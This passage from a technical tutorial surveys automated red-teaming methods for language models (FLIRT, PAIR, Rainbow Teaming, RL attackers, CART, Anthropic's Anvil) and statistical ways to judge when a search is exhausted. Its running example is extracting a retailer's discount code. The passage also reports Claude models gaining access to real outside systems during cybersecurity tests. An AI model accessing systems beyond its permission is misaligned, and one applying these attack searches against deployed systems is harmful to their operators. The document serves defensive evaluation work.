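| Example selection (2022 method) | 33.6% | 97.8% | 330 |

Scoring has the highest success rate but only the third-highest estimate of distinct successes. The estimate assumes that repeated inputs succeed no more often than unique ones. Repeats probably do succeed more often, because the search repeats what works, and correcting for this would make scoring look even worse.

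The comparison with the 2022 method is not quite fair. Mehrabi and colleagues gave that method a pool of 1,000 graded inputs to draw examples from, whereas the original version had half a million, and a smaller pool contains fewer good examples. However, grading the pool required 1,000 extra queries that the FLIRT searches didn't use.

Amazon has used an adapted version of FLIRT on its own models. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), human evaluators supplied the starting examples for each risk category, and successful inputs went into the next round. The process ran "for a chosen number of iterations".

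### Predicting grades before paying for them

When each query to the target takes a lot of time or money, it helps to predict which inputs are worth sending. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this with a *surrogate*, a statistical model that is quick to run and predicts the grader's score for each input. The surrogate takes a numerical summary of the input's meaning and returns a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. The predicted score is high when the input resembles earlier ones that scored highly, and the uncertainty is high when it resembles nothing tried so far.

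The search begins by sending a random sample from a large pool of candidate inputs. It fits the surrogate to the grades, uses it to choose the next batch, sends that batch, and refits. For each candidate u, it tries to maximise

$$\text{predicted score}(u)-\lambda\times\text{overlap}(u)$$

where the overlap term measures how repetitive the wording of the failures would become if u joined them. The search adjusts λ as it goes, to keep the failures varied. It then picks the candidates with the largest *expected improvement* over the best result so far. Expected improvement counts possible gains and ignores possible losses, so an uncertain candidate can beat one with a slightly higher prediction.

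Ordinary Bayesian optimisation looks for a single best input, but a red-teamer usually wants many failures. The researchers therefore cap the score to beat at the threshold for failure. A new failure then counts as an improvement even if it is milder than the worst one found so far.

They tested the method on BlenderBot, an open chatbot with three billion parameters. The pool held one million machine-written messages, and the budget was 20,000 queries. Choosing messages at random succeeded 0.8% of the time, or about 160 times. Choosing them with the surrogate raised this to 10.3%. A version that could also replace words in the chosen messages reached 39.1%, or about 7,800 successes. Fine-tuning a generator on successful messages, as in the 2022 work, reached 12.0%, but only after the chatbot had answered all one million messages in the pool.

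The offensiveness of the messages themselves was sometimes a better guide than feedback from the target. On another pool, the researchers sent the 20,000 messages that a classifier rated most offensive. This succeeded 41.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the basic surrogate. When they gave the surrogate the same ratings, it reached 52.5%. Some of the method's success came from rude messages provoking rude replies. After the researchers removed offensive messages from the first pool, the success rate of their best version fell from 41.2% to 15.6%, although random choice then succeeded only 0.6% of the time.

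The search ends when it has used up its query budget. Lee and colleagues don't use expected improvement to decide when to stop, although in principle they could, since a low value means that the surrogate predicts little gain from another query. Such a rule would not account for inputs outside the pool, or for failures that the surrogate has no basis for predicting.

### Rewriting one message

Iterative rewriting, the method in the discount-code example, focuses on a single goal. It works best with a grader that distinguishes near misses from flat refusals.

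This method stops work on a goal at the first success or after a set number of rounds. "Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" (Chao et al., 2023) introduced PAIR, the best-known version. In Franco's tests of Anthropic's models, the limit was 96 messages per goal. Tree search, which Franco also used, develops several rewrites at once and drops the weaker ones.

*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) classifies PAIR as a method that refines its inputs automatically but keeps no memory of attacks, so a success on one goal does not help with the next. The retailer could use PAIR to find out whether anyone can get the discount code out of the model, but it would be much less useful for finding out how many different ways would work.

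### Keeping the best input in each category

Archive methods are designed to find many different failures. They divide the possible inputs into a grid and keep the best input found so far in each cell. The approach comes from MAP-Elites, a 2015 algorithm by Mouret and Clune. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) adapted it to language models, using a grid that might have risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other.

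Suppose the retailer uses its three goals as rows and the customer's tone as columns. Each cell holds one message and its score from 1 to 10. The arrows show the changes after three steps.

| | Polite | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| State the code | 3 → 4 | 2 |
| Confirm a guess | 7 | empty → 5 |
| Apply the discount | 2 | 4 |

In each step, the search picks a stored message and a target cell, then prompts the generator to rewrite the message to fit that cell. Suppose it picks the message that scored 7 all three times.

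1. It aims for the empty cell, "confirm a guess, urgent". The rewritten message scores 5, and the search stores it because the cell has no other message.
2. It aims for "state the code, polite". The new message scores 4 and replaces the one that scored 3.
3. It aims for "apply the discount, urgent". The new message scores 3, which is worse than the 4 already there, so the search discards it.

A search that kept only its best message overall would have discarded all three, since none scored above 7. The archive keeps two of them because it compares each message only with others in the same cell. Weak messages in neglected cells can then become starting points for better ones.

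Rainbow Teaming uses a judge model to compare the new input with the one already in the cell, rather than comparing stored scores as in this example. A safety classifier's score affects only which cell the search tries next. The method also limits how much wording inputs can share. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that moving inputs between cells is worthwhile because an input that works in one category may work in another after fairly small changes.

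*RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the limit of one input per cell. It also describes two other variants: Ruby Teaming, which adds a memory to the search, and Ferret, which ranks candidate inputs by score. Finding a failure in every cell isn't enough reason to stop, because under this limit a cell with fifty different failures looks the same as a cell with one. The grid also has no cells for categories the tester forgot to include.

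*AgenticRed* (2026) applies the archive idea to whole red-teaming programs. A language model writes several new search systems in each generation, tests them on a benchmark, and keeps the best performers in the archive. Later generations also receive a record of which inputs succeeded and failed. Each score summarises an entire run of a search system, so one step takes far more compute than testing one message.

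### What the reward should include

A generator trained only on grades will repeat itself or produce strange text if that scores well. To prevent this, designers add other terms to the reward. A general form is

$$R(x,y)=g(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x)+\mu\,\ell(x)$$

Here g is the grade of the response y to input x, and s is how similar x is to earlier inputs. The last term, ℓ, is the average log-probability per word that an ordinary language model assigns to x. It is close to zero for natural text and very negative for gibberish. The weights λ and μ set how much novelty and likelihood count.

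The table shows the effect on three invented messages, with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.05.

| Message | g | s | ℓ | Full reward | Without novelty term | Without likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of an earlier success | 0.90 | 0.95 | −3 | 0.28 | **0.75** | 0.43 |
| New message in ordinary language | 0.70 | 0.20 | −3 | **0.45** | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| String of odd characters | 0.95 | 0.10 | −10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | **0.90** |

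With all three terms, the new message scores highest. Without the novelty term, the generator would score highest by copying its earlier success, and without the likelihood term, by writing gibberish.

The novelty term, which rewards the generator for inputs unlike those it has already produced, comes from curiosity-driven red-teaming (Hong et al., 2024). *TriPlay-RL* borrows the idea and measures similarity in both wording and meaning, since a paraphrase can change the wording but keep the meaning. The signs in its printed formulas would reward similarity, which contradicts the accompanying text, so they are presumably an error in the write-up.

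The likelihood term keeps the search on inputs that a real user might send. ASTPrompter, another trained red-teamer, includes one. A likelihood term makes less sense when the concern is a determined attacker, who can paste in any string that works.

The penalty that Perez and colleagues used does part of both jobs. It is the KL divergence between the generator's distribution p_r and that of the starting model p_0:

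$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\left[\log p_r(x)-\log p_0(x)\right]$$

The first logarithm penalises the generator for concentrating on a few inputs, and the second penalises text to which the starting model assigns low probability. With a weight of 0.3, the penalty was too weak to stop the "invisible" questions from dominating.

TriPlay-RL's reward also includes a term for preserving meaning. Its attacker rewrites a given harmful request, and a judge model checks that the new version still asks for the same thing. Without this check, the attacker could score well by switching to an easier request. The reward also adds up successes against several target models, which discourages tricks that work on only one of them.

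Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested their system with and without a requirement that inputs be diverse. The full system found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, across all six of their threat categories. Without the requirement, it found 39 in four categories, and the number of new attack patterns fell from 12 to 6. The vulnerability count fell by only 17%, so someone watching that alone could easily miss the loss of variety.

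Adding a novelty term can also do harm. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) gave the novelty term the same weight as the grade. In one configuration, the trained attacker became more varied and more successful on goals it had not trained on, but did slightly worse on familiar ones. In the configuration that had previously worked best, training collapsed and the attacker performed very poorly. The researchers ran each configuration only once and did not try other weights, so a smaller novelty term might have avoided the collapse.

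### Recent trained and closed-loop systems

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in ordinary language. A large model first turns each goal into specific examples, possible disguises and a scoring rubric. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, uses an example and a disguise to write an attack. The target responds, and a judge model applies the rubric. The reward is −0.2 for output that contains no usable attack, 0 for a failed attack, and 1 for a successful one.

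The training set had 36,220 prompts covering 15 goals. The attacker wrote five attacks per prompt in each of three passes through the data, so training required up to about 540,000 attempts. Each pass took about 15 hours on two machines with eight high-end graphics processors each. On the goals it had trained on, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the same model before training. On six new goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% before training.

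The much smaller gain on new goals suggests that the attacker mostly learned to pursue the goals in its training set. Success on some new goals peaked after the first pass and then declined. The grading also differed, since a judge model scored the familiar goals and fixed detection programs scored the new ones. On some new goals, every attack failed because the rewritten goal descriptions no longer matched what the detector checked for. A tester who saw only the zero success rate might have concluded that the target was secure.

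TriPlay-RL trains the attacker, the target and the grader in turn. It starts from 200 harmful requests and nine ways of disguising them, and trains for 16 iterations of 200 steps. In tests on separate models, with GPT-5.2 as judge, the largest attacker's success rate rose from 22% to 68% against Qwen3-8B and from 13% to 32% against a DeepSeek model. Meanwhile, the success rate of one standard set of attacks against the largest target fell from 31.5% to 4.6% after ten iterations. Updating the target is useful for training, but it complicates any conclusion about the target because earlier attempts were made against a different version.

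Other recent systems adapt without training any model. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research, use past results to decide which category of risk to test next. In each round, the system:

1. reviews earlier results and chooses a risk category and a testing strategy;
2. retrieves a related case from existing benchmarks, if one is available;
3. has a generator write a new test that differs from recent and high-scoring ones;
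4. runs the test, grades the outcome and saves the record.

After trying each category once, CART usually chooses by Thompson sampling. For a category with f failures in n tests, it draws a random number from a Beta distribution:

$$\theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}(f+1,\;n-f+1)$$

CART then tests the category with the highest draw. Draws for a category with three failures in four tests average 0.67, while draws for an untested category are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If these were the only two categories, CART would pick the untested one a third of the time. Draws for a category with no failures in ten tests average 0.08, so CART would seldom pick it. CART can therefore focus on known weaknesses and still test other categories occasionally.

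The formula counts failures without regard to severity, so the search can use a large share of its tests on mild problems that occur often. In one set of experiments, most tests went to the categories for poor expression of uncertainty and for false statements that later reasoning builds on.

Zhang and colleagues gave each CART run 1,000 rounds for chat models and 3,200 for AI agents with simulated tools. The baseline sent benchmark prompts unchanged and used the same judge. CART found a higher failure rate on every target that had a baseline, with the largest gaps for agents. However, CART wrote tests for 12 kinds of failure, including excessive refusal, even when it started from benchmarks of harmful requests. Some of the gain therefore comes from testing for different failures rather than from better attacks on the same goals.

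A more informative experiment kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and tested all 49 pairings of seven models as generator and judge. Averaged over the judges, GPT-5.5 as generator found failures in 58% of tests, the next-best generator in 26%, and the weakest in 13%. The choice of generator accounted for 74% of the variation in results and the choice of judge for 6%, with the rest due to particular pairings or chance. Each pairing had only one run.

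A tester who finds few failures may mistake a weak generator for a fairly strong target. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8 as generator and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as judge, and found failures in 9.7% of tests on Kimi. With GPT-5.5 as generator and the same judge, the figure was 77%.

A steady failure rate is not a reason to stop. When the researchers followed GPT-5.5's runs up to 285 tests, the average cumulative rate settled at about 58%, which they take as a sign that the estimate had become stable. But it also means that the search was still finding failures in more than half of its tests. A lack of early failures can also mislead. In a separate 99-round run, the first failure came in round 13.

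### Which methods say when to stop

Most of these methods stop after a preset number of valid questions, rounds, queries or training steps. CART's only stated limit is its number of rounds. Rewriting can stop work on a goal before reaching its limit, but only if an attack has succeeded. Padmakumar and colleagues choose the best version of their attacker by its success on 100 validation prompts, but this doesn't determine whether the target has been tested enough.

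Wei and colleagues go a little further. They describe red-teaming as choosing a set of inputs A that maximises the total vulnerability score, subject to three constraints:

$$|A|\le N_{\max},\qquad D(A)\ge\delta,\qquad C(A)\ge\gamma$$

The first constraint limits the number of inputs (1,000 in the main experiment), the second requires a minimum diversity (0.7), and the third requires failures in a minimum share of the threat categories (0.8). With the same query budget, the system produced 47 findings, compared with 23 for AdvPrompter (an earlier automated attack), 18 for standard templates, 12 for three human experts and 5 for random prompts.

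The search stops when it reaches its budget or when coverage shows diminishing returns. The second condition is the only one among these systems that depends on how much the search is still finding across the whole campaign. The paper doesn't specify how small the returns must be or over how many attempts to measure them, so another tester could not apply the rule in the same way.

In its own experiments, raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 inputs increased the number of findings from 47 to 49. Removing the limit increased it to 52, and the reported efficiency implies that this run used about 4,700 inputs. Returns had diminished but not reached zero. All three runs covered all six categories, so a rule based only on the number of categories with a failure would have shown no benefit in continuing past 1,000 inputs.

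### Choosing a method

None of the methods in the table needs access to the target's weights, though reinforcement learning requires sending the target a very large number of queries. The budgets come from the experiments above, except the one for archives, which is based on how the method works. A tester can also combine methods, for example by filling an archive with generate-and-filter and then rewriting the most promising message in each cell.

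| Method | Access to the target | Budget | Type of grade | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-and-filter | Cheap queries in bulk | Up to hundreds of thousands of attempts | Pass or fail | Many different failures, if they are fairly common |
| Example selection | Cheap queries in bulk | A large graded pool, then further attempts | Probability or score | More failures like those already found, with reasonable variety |
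| In-context feedback (FLIRT) | Ordinary queries | About 1,000 attempts | Pass or fail, or a score for the scoring rules | Many failures near some known examples |
| Bayesian optimisation | Costly or limited queries | 5,000 to 20,000 attempts and a large pool of candidates | Numerical score | Many failures within or near the pool |
| Iterative rewriting (PAIR) | Ordinary queries | Tens of attempts per goal | Score that separates near misses from refusals | One failure on each listed goal |
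| Archive (Rainbow Teaming) | Ordinary queries | Several attempts per cell at least | Comparison of two candidates | Different failures across known categories |
| Category selection (CART) | Ordinary queries or a simulated tool environment | 1,000 to 3,200 rounds | Pass or fail, with severity for reporting | Finding and following up weak areas |
| Reinforcement learning | Very many queries, often to a local copy | Hundreds of thousands of attempts | Pass or fail if successes are common enough, otherwise a score | An attacker for repeated use on similar goals |

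## Telling a stalled search from an exhausted one

Suppose the retailer's discount-code search runs for a day and finds nothing new after the first hour. The search may be exhausted, with few failures left to find, or it may have stalled and be missing failures that exist. A chart of findings against attempts is flat in both cases. Exhaustion is a reason to end the campaign, but a stall is a reason to continue with a different method.

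### How a search stalls

The table shows invented logs from four stalled searches for the discount code, scored from 1 (reveals nothing) to 10 (reveals the whole code).

| Cause | Scores of ten attempts in a row | Other signs in the log |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nearly identical refusals, whatever the message |
| Local optimum | 1, 3, 4, 6, 6, 5, 6, 6, 5, 6 | Recent messages are all small edits of one earlier message |
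| One success repeated | 2, 5, 10, 10, 9, 10, 10, 10, 9, 10 | The same few words in almost every successful message |
| Unreached region | 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 1, 4, 2, 3, 2 | No message in some whole category, such as a second language |

If every answer scores 1, a feedback search has no basis for preferring one message to another and does no better than random rewording. This can happen when a safety filter replaces every blocked answer with the same refusal, or when the grader, like the StrongREJECT rubric, gives all refusals the same score. One way to check is to repeat the search with the scores shuffled among the attempts. If it does just as well, the real scores weren't guiding it. A very safe target would also produce all ones, so uniform scores suggest a stalled search but don't prove it.

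A local optimum is a message that scores higher than every small variation on it but lower than some very different message. For example, a message might score 6 by getting the retailer's model to confirm that a staff code exists and give its first letter. Getting the rest of the code might require a new topic whose first message would score only 2, and the search would discard that message. If the log records which earlier message each attempt came from, the tester can see that the recent attempts all descend from one message.

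Repetition is harder to notice because the success rate stays high. For example, the reinforcement-learning generator of Perez and colleagues kept producing "invisible" questions. Counting new failure types per hundred attempts, instead of successes, reveals the stall. The usual remedies are novelty rewards and archives.

The scores can't show that the search missed a region, because the log holds no attempts from there. The tester has to compare the log with a separate list of what customers could send, sorted by language, length, subject and so on, and look for empty categories. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a mistake of this kind in the company's search of its own records. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained access to real outside systems.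 It missed a fourth because the scan had left out the set of transcripts containing it.

Faults in the tester's own tools can also stall a search. For example, the generator may refuse to write attacks. Anthropic measured this with Anvil, an automated red-teaming system built on its Claude models. When the attacking model's own safeguards were switched on, they blocked up to 97% of sessions, most of them at the first request, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report. A tester who counts the generator's refusals as failed attacks will overestimate how well the target resists attack.

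The grader may also miss successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a set of three automated evaluators against human labels on 600 attempts. The evaluators agreed with the human labels 89.0% of the time but missed 23.6% of the real successes. For the two models that failed most often, the sample contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged attempts. In a campaign, unflagged attempts usually far outnumber flagged ones, so the evaluators could miss a larger share of successes. A miss during a feedback search also causes the search to abandon a direction that was working.

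Some defences produce the opposite error, making a search look more successful than it is. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) describes models trained so that, when an attack gets through, the output looks harmful to automated judges but gives less usable guidance. Six outside AI safety researchers rated such outputs less actionable. This is good for the public, but a search that drops a goal after the first flagged success may stop at a decoy, just as PAIR can stop at a false positive. The sign of this is a high logged success rate on answers that human readers consider nearly useless.

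### Broken gradients in image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers had mistaken stalled searches for strong defences years earlier. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. The standard attack computes the gradient, which is the direction of pixel changes that increases the classifier's error fastest, then takes a small step in that direction and repeats.

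Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of each pixel to one of 16 levels before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change in brightness usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress. Slightly larger changes, still too small to notice, push pixels over the rounding thresholds and can fool the classifier as before, so adversarial examples still exist even though this attack doesn't find them.

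Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named the effect in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and found that seven relied on it. They then repaired the attacks. When a step such as rounding had no useful gradient, they used a smooth approximation of that step to compute one. When a defence randomly changed the image, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The repaired attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially, within the limits on image changes that the defences' designers had set.

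The paper also lists symptoms that suggest a search is malfunctioning: an attack that takes many steps does worse than one that takes a single step, an attack with access to the gradient does worse than one without it, or random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none. In each case, a search with more information or effort does worse than one with less. Red-teamers of language models can make the same comparison. If random rewording gets the discount code out and the feedback loop doesn't, the loop is broken.

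*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned this experience into a checklist for anyone claiming that a defence works. The table gives four of the checks, each with a rough counterpart in language-model testing.

| Check for image classifiers | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| Run the attack until its success curve flattens | Double the budget and see whether the search meets more goals |
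| Start from several random points | Restart the search with no history |
| Confirm that an unlimited attack succeeds on 100% of images | Remove the safeguards and confirm that the search meets every goal |
| Try an attack that doesn't use gradients | Add a method that doesn't use the same grades |

The unlimited attack tests only whether the attack itself works. With no limit on changes to an image, the attack can replace a cat with a dog, and no classifier can be expected to call the result a cat. If the attack still fails on some images, it must be faulty. The retailer could run a similar check by telling a copy of the model that it may give the code to anyone who asks. If the search still reports nothing, the fault lies in the generator, the grader or the software connecting them. This control can also expose impossible goals, such as getting a model to apply a discount when it has no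 access to the order system.

A flat success curve shows that one attack has stopped improving, but the search may not be exhausted. The attacks in the 2018 work also had flat curves before the researchers repaired them.

### Stronger searches of language models

Evaluations of language-model defences have had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations had typically used fixed lists of attacks, or weak searches not designed for the defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used several kinds of search, including reinforcement learning and human testers. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

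Anvil, an automated system built by Anthropic, gives a more direct comparison because weaker and stronger searchers worked on the same targets. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report failures. It compared the system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives 6 October as the date it met the goal. Anthropic described the system publicly, under the name Anvil, in November.

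In one such bounty, human testers spent about 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe failure on one of eight questions and weaker ones on three others, 智东西 reports. Anvil attempted the same eight questions against three generations of classifier, giving 24 comparisons with the best human submission. Its results were more severe in 23 and equally severe in the other. Anvil's runs took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*.

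Anyone who mistook the bounty for an exhausted search would have concluded that seven of the eight questions had no severe failures left to find. The 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they count as fewer than 24 independent results, but there is little doubt about their overall direction.

In another test, human experts and Anvil searched for leaks of a model's hidden reasoning. The experts sent about 102,200 requests before they found their first substantial leak, and Anvil sent 435. This 235-fold difference is probably not very stable, because each figure comes from a single event and depends partly on luck. Researchers can also give Anvil strategies to start from, which may account for some of its speed. A more reliable result is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks after 102,200 requests. The experts were slower, but the worst leaks they found were about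 as severe as Anvil's.

Automated searches can be weak too. Anthropic's best earlier system, which had fewer tools and less feedback than Anvil, succeeded on 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks. Anvil succeeded on 118 with a similar budget, so a better search could have succeeded on at least 43 of the 49 tasks the earlier system failed.

Replaying a fixed set of attacks was the weakest search, and it came closest to finding nothing. As Anthropic revised the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning, the share of replayed attacks they missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Anvil, an adaptive search, could still produce a substantial leak in half of its test sessions on Opus 5.5 with the current classifiers, but it needed 9,003 requests, up from 2,631 earlier. The defence had improved by a factor of nearly 80 against the replayed attacks, but by a factor of about three against the adaptive search.

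Anvil also tends to succeed more often when a more capable Claude model runs it. A run that finds nothing would therefore be evidence only about what that model could find at the time, and a stronger model might make the same search productive again.

### Measuring effort

A search may find nothing because of who is searching, so a report of such a search should state how much effort went into it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports this effort for four versions of the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paid testers looked for a single strategy that would work on eight target questions. A finding counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the questions that a scoring rubric rated at least half as complete as those from a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak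 had to do this for all eight.

The researchers' two main measures were the discovery rate (high-risk findings per thousand attempts) and the discovery time (the number of hours a finding took).

| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 27 hours on average for four universal jailbreaks |
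| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 hours for one universal jailbreak |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 33 hours on average for high-risk findings |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 30 hours for the only finding |

Unlike a count, the rate can be compared across campaigns of different sizes. The production system has the lowest rate, after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but a rate based on one finding is very uncertain. If that system were exactly as weak as the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The true uncertainty is larger because testers build on their own earlier attempts. The testers' rewards and questions also changed between some campaigns.

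Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours was the longest minimum discovery time of any system they tested. A minimum is an awkward measure, though, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will tend to be quicker than the only discovery in another campaign, even if all the failures are equally hard to find. It also ignores people who worked for 60 hours and found nothing. The number of requests at which half of the sessions succeed, which Anthropic reported for Anvil, avoids both problems because it accounts for unsuccessful sessions and doesn't get smaller just because there are more sessions.

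The two-stage cascade shows how much these figures depend on who is searching. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 attempts, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools. The production system's record of no universal jailbreaks comes from a similar bounty, so it is better evidence about what bounty participants can find than about what experts with such tools can find.

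### Restarts, second methods and larger budgets

When a search stops producing results, a tester can run several tests to find out why. The one that uses the fewest resources is a restart with a new random seed, new starting messages and no history. Suppose a search has a 20% chance of starting in a useful direction and succeeding within 100 attempts, and otherwise gets stuck for good. A single run of 1,000 attempts then has a 20% chance of success. Splitting those attempts into ten separate runs of 100 raises the chance of at least one success to 89%.

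If any restart meets a goal that the original search missed, the original had stalled. If ten restarts all fail, the 95% upper bound on a single run's chance of success is still about 26%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Restarts also share any defects in the method, so a new random seed won't help if the generator never writes in Polish.

A second search method can help tell a stalled search from an exhausted one, provided it is unlikely to stall in the same places as the first. Two rewriting loops with the same generator and grader are likely to do so. It is better to pair a rewriting loop with a large batch of unguided messages, or an automated search with human testers. The second method doesn't need to be stronger overall. Anthropic sampled attack records from Anvil and from its human testers and had Claude sort them into 54 groups of strategies. Both sides had used 30 of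 these, only the humans had used 18, and only Anvil had used 6. The human testers had therefore tried more kinds of attack, although their findings were less severe. Some of the 18 may be missing from Anvil's list only because they fell outside the sample, and the 18 scored lower than Anvil's six (a median of 0.38 against 0.65).

Neither test helps if the search is sound but too short. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Anvil completed most tasks within 100 to 1,000 messages when the target's safeguards were off. With the safeguards on, it took 1,000 to 10,000. A tester with a limit of 1,000 messages per task would have seen a working search complete almost no tasks with the safeguards on, and might have concluded that the safeguards stopped attacks that only needed more messages.

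Raising the budget tenfold on every goal is usually impractical, but a random subset is enough for an estimate. Suppose a campaign leaves 300 goals unmet, and the tester picks 30 of them at random and gives each ten times the original budget. This uses the same total budget as repeating the campaign on all 300. If three of the 30 now succeed, an estimated 10% of the unmet goals could be met with the larger budget, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 26%. If none succeeds, the share could still be nearly 10%. The selection has to be random because results from the most promising goals would not be a reliable guide to the others.

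### Planted failures

All these tests can come back clean because every search the tester tried misses the same failures. The tester can measure directly how much a search misses by planting failures for it to find. Harlan Mills proposed this for ordinary software in 1972, suggesting that known errors be inserted into a program to see what share of them testers find.

The retailer could make 40 copies of its customer-service model and give each one a hidden weakness, such as an instruction to reveal the code to anyone who mentions a certain branch. Someone outside the search team should write the weaknesses. The team then runs its usual search on each copy, with the same budget as in the real campaign. Suppose it finds 28 of the 40 weaknesses, a recovery rate of 70%. The 95% Wilson interval is

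$$\frac{\hat r+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With r̂ = 0.70, n = 40 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for the share of planted weaknesses the search finds runs from 55% to 82%. If the real model has one weakness that is about as hard to find as the planted ones, the search will miss it an estimated 30% of the time, with an interval of 18% to 45%.

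The retailer can use this to interpret a clean search of the real model. Suppose it thought beforehand that there was an even chance of one such weakness. After the clean search, the probability is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.30}{0.5\times 0.30+0.5}\approx 23\%$$

Using the ends of the interval instead gives 15% and 31%. The search has roughly halved the retailer's concern, which may be a smaller reduction than expected after a day without findings.

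The calculation depends on the planted failures resembling real ones, and people tend to plant failures they already know how to find. Varying the difficulty and reporting each level separately helps. Suppose 20 of the planted failures were easy and the search found 19, while the other 20 were hard and it found 9. The recovery rate for hard failures is 45%, with an interval from 26% to 66%. If there was a 50% chance that a hard failure existed before the search, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 35%. Real failures that have survived earlier testing are probably closer to the hard group.

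Planted failures also lose their value if the team adjusts the search until it finds them, so the team should tune on one set and measure on another. Skye and Eam (2026) took this precaution in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, where they had an AI agent improve another model's safety. The agent could test its work repeatedly on 338 questions, but they held back another 337 until it had chosen its final version.

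Known failures can test a search in the same way as planted ones, with no extra work. After finding the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic widened its scan to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding four out of four is not conclusive, because a scan that catches each incident only 47% of the time would still find all four about one time in twenty. All four incidents also occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built, with the same kind of faulty network set-up, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the wider scan. Finding them again is good evidence that the scan would catch another incident of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it would catch incidents that look different.

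## Estimating what random testing has not yet found

Testers can use planted failures to estimate how much a search misses only if those failures resemble real ones. The log of a random campaign also provides evidence of how much the search has missed. If many things in it appear only once, many more probably haven't appeared at all. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species a wildlife survey has missed, and Böhme (2018) applied their methods to software in *STADS*, short for "software testing as species discovery".

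### Tests as samples

In this framework, a program's possible inputs are like the animals in a forest, and each test is one animal caught. A *species* is any distinct thing the tester records about a test, such as the path it takes through the code, a statement it reaches or a crash it causes. For a language model, a species might be a failure type. As in a rainforest, a few species are very common and most are rare. Software testers can collect far more samples than ecologists, because a fuzzer can run a million tests in a few minutes. In a survey Böhme cites, 102 ecologists spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from about half a hectare.

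The framework uses three measures of what a campaign has left to find:

- The *residual risk*, as before, concerns only undiscovered bugs.
- The *discovery probability* is the probability that the next test shows anything new.
- The *coverage rate* is the average number of new things that the next test will show.

Suppose the retailer fuzzes the program behind its checkout page. The next test has a 0.2% chance of showing one new thing and a 0.1% chance of showing ten, one of which is a crash. Otherwise it shows nothing new. The residual risk is 0.1%, the discovery probability is 0.3%, and the coverage rate is 0.002 × 1 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.012. In general,

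$$\text{residual risk}\le\text{discovery probability}\le\text{coverage rate}$$

The first inequality holds because a new bug is itself something new. The second holds because a test that shows ten new things counts once towards the discovery probability and ten times towards the coverage rate. The coverage rate is an average count, so it can exceed 1. If every test belongs to exactly one species, the coverage rate equals the discovery probability.

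### The Good-Turing estimator

*When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, describes how Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised a way to estimate the discovery probability while breaking German naval codes at Bletchley Park. The key for each Enigma message included a three-letter group that the sender chose from a book, and senders chose some groups much more often than others. Turing wanted to estimate the chance that an unknown group was one the codebreakers had already seen. Good published the method in 1953.

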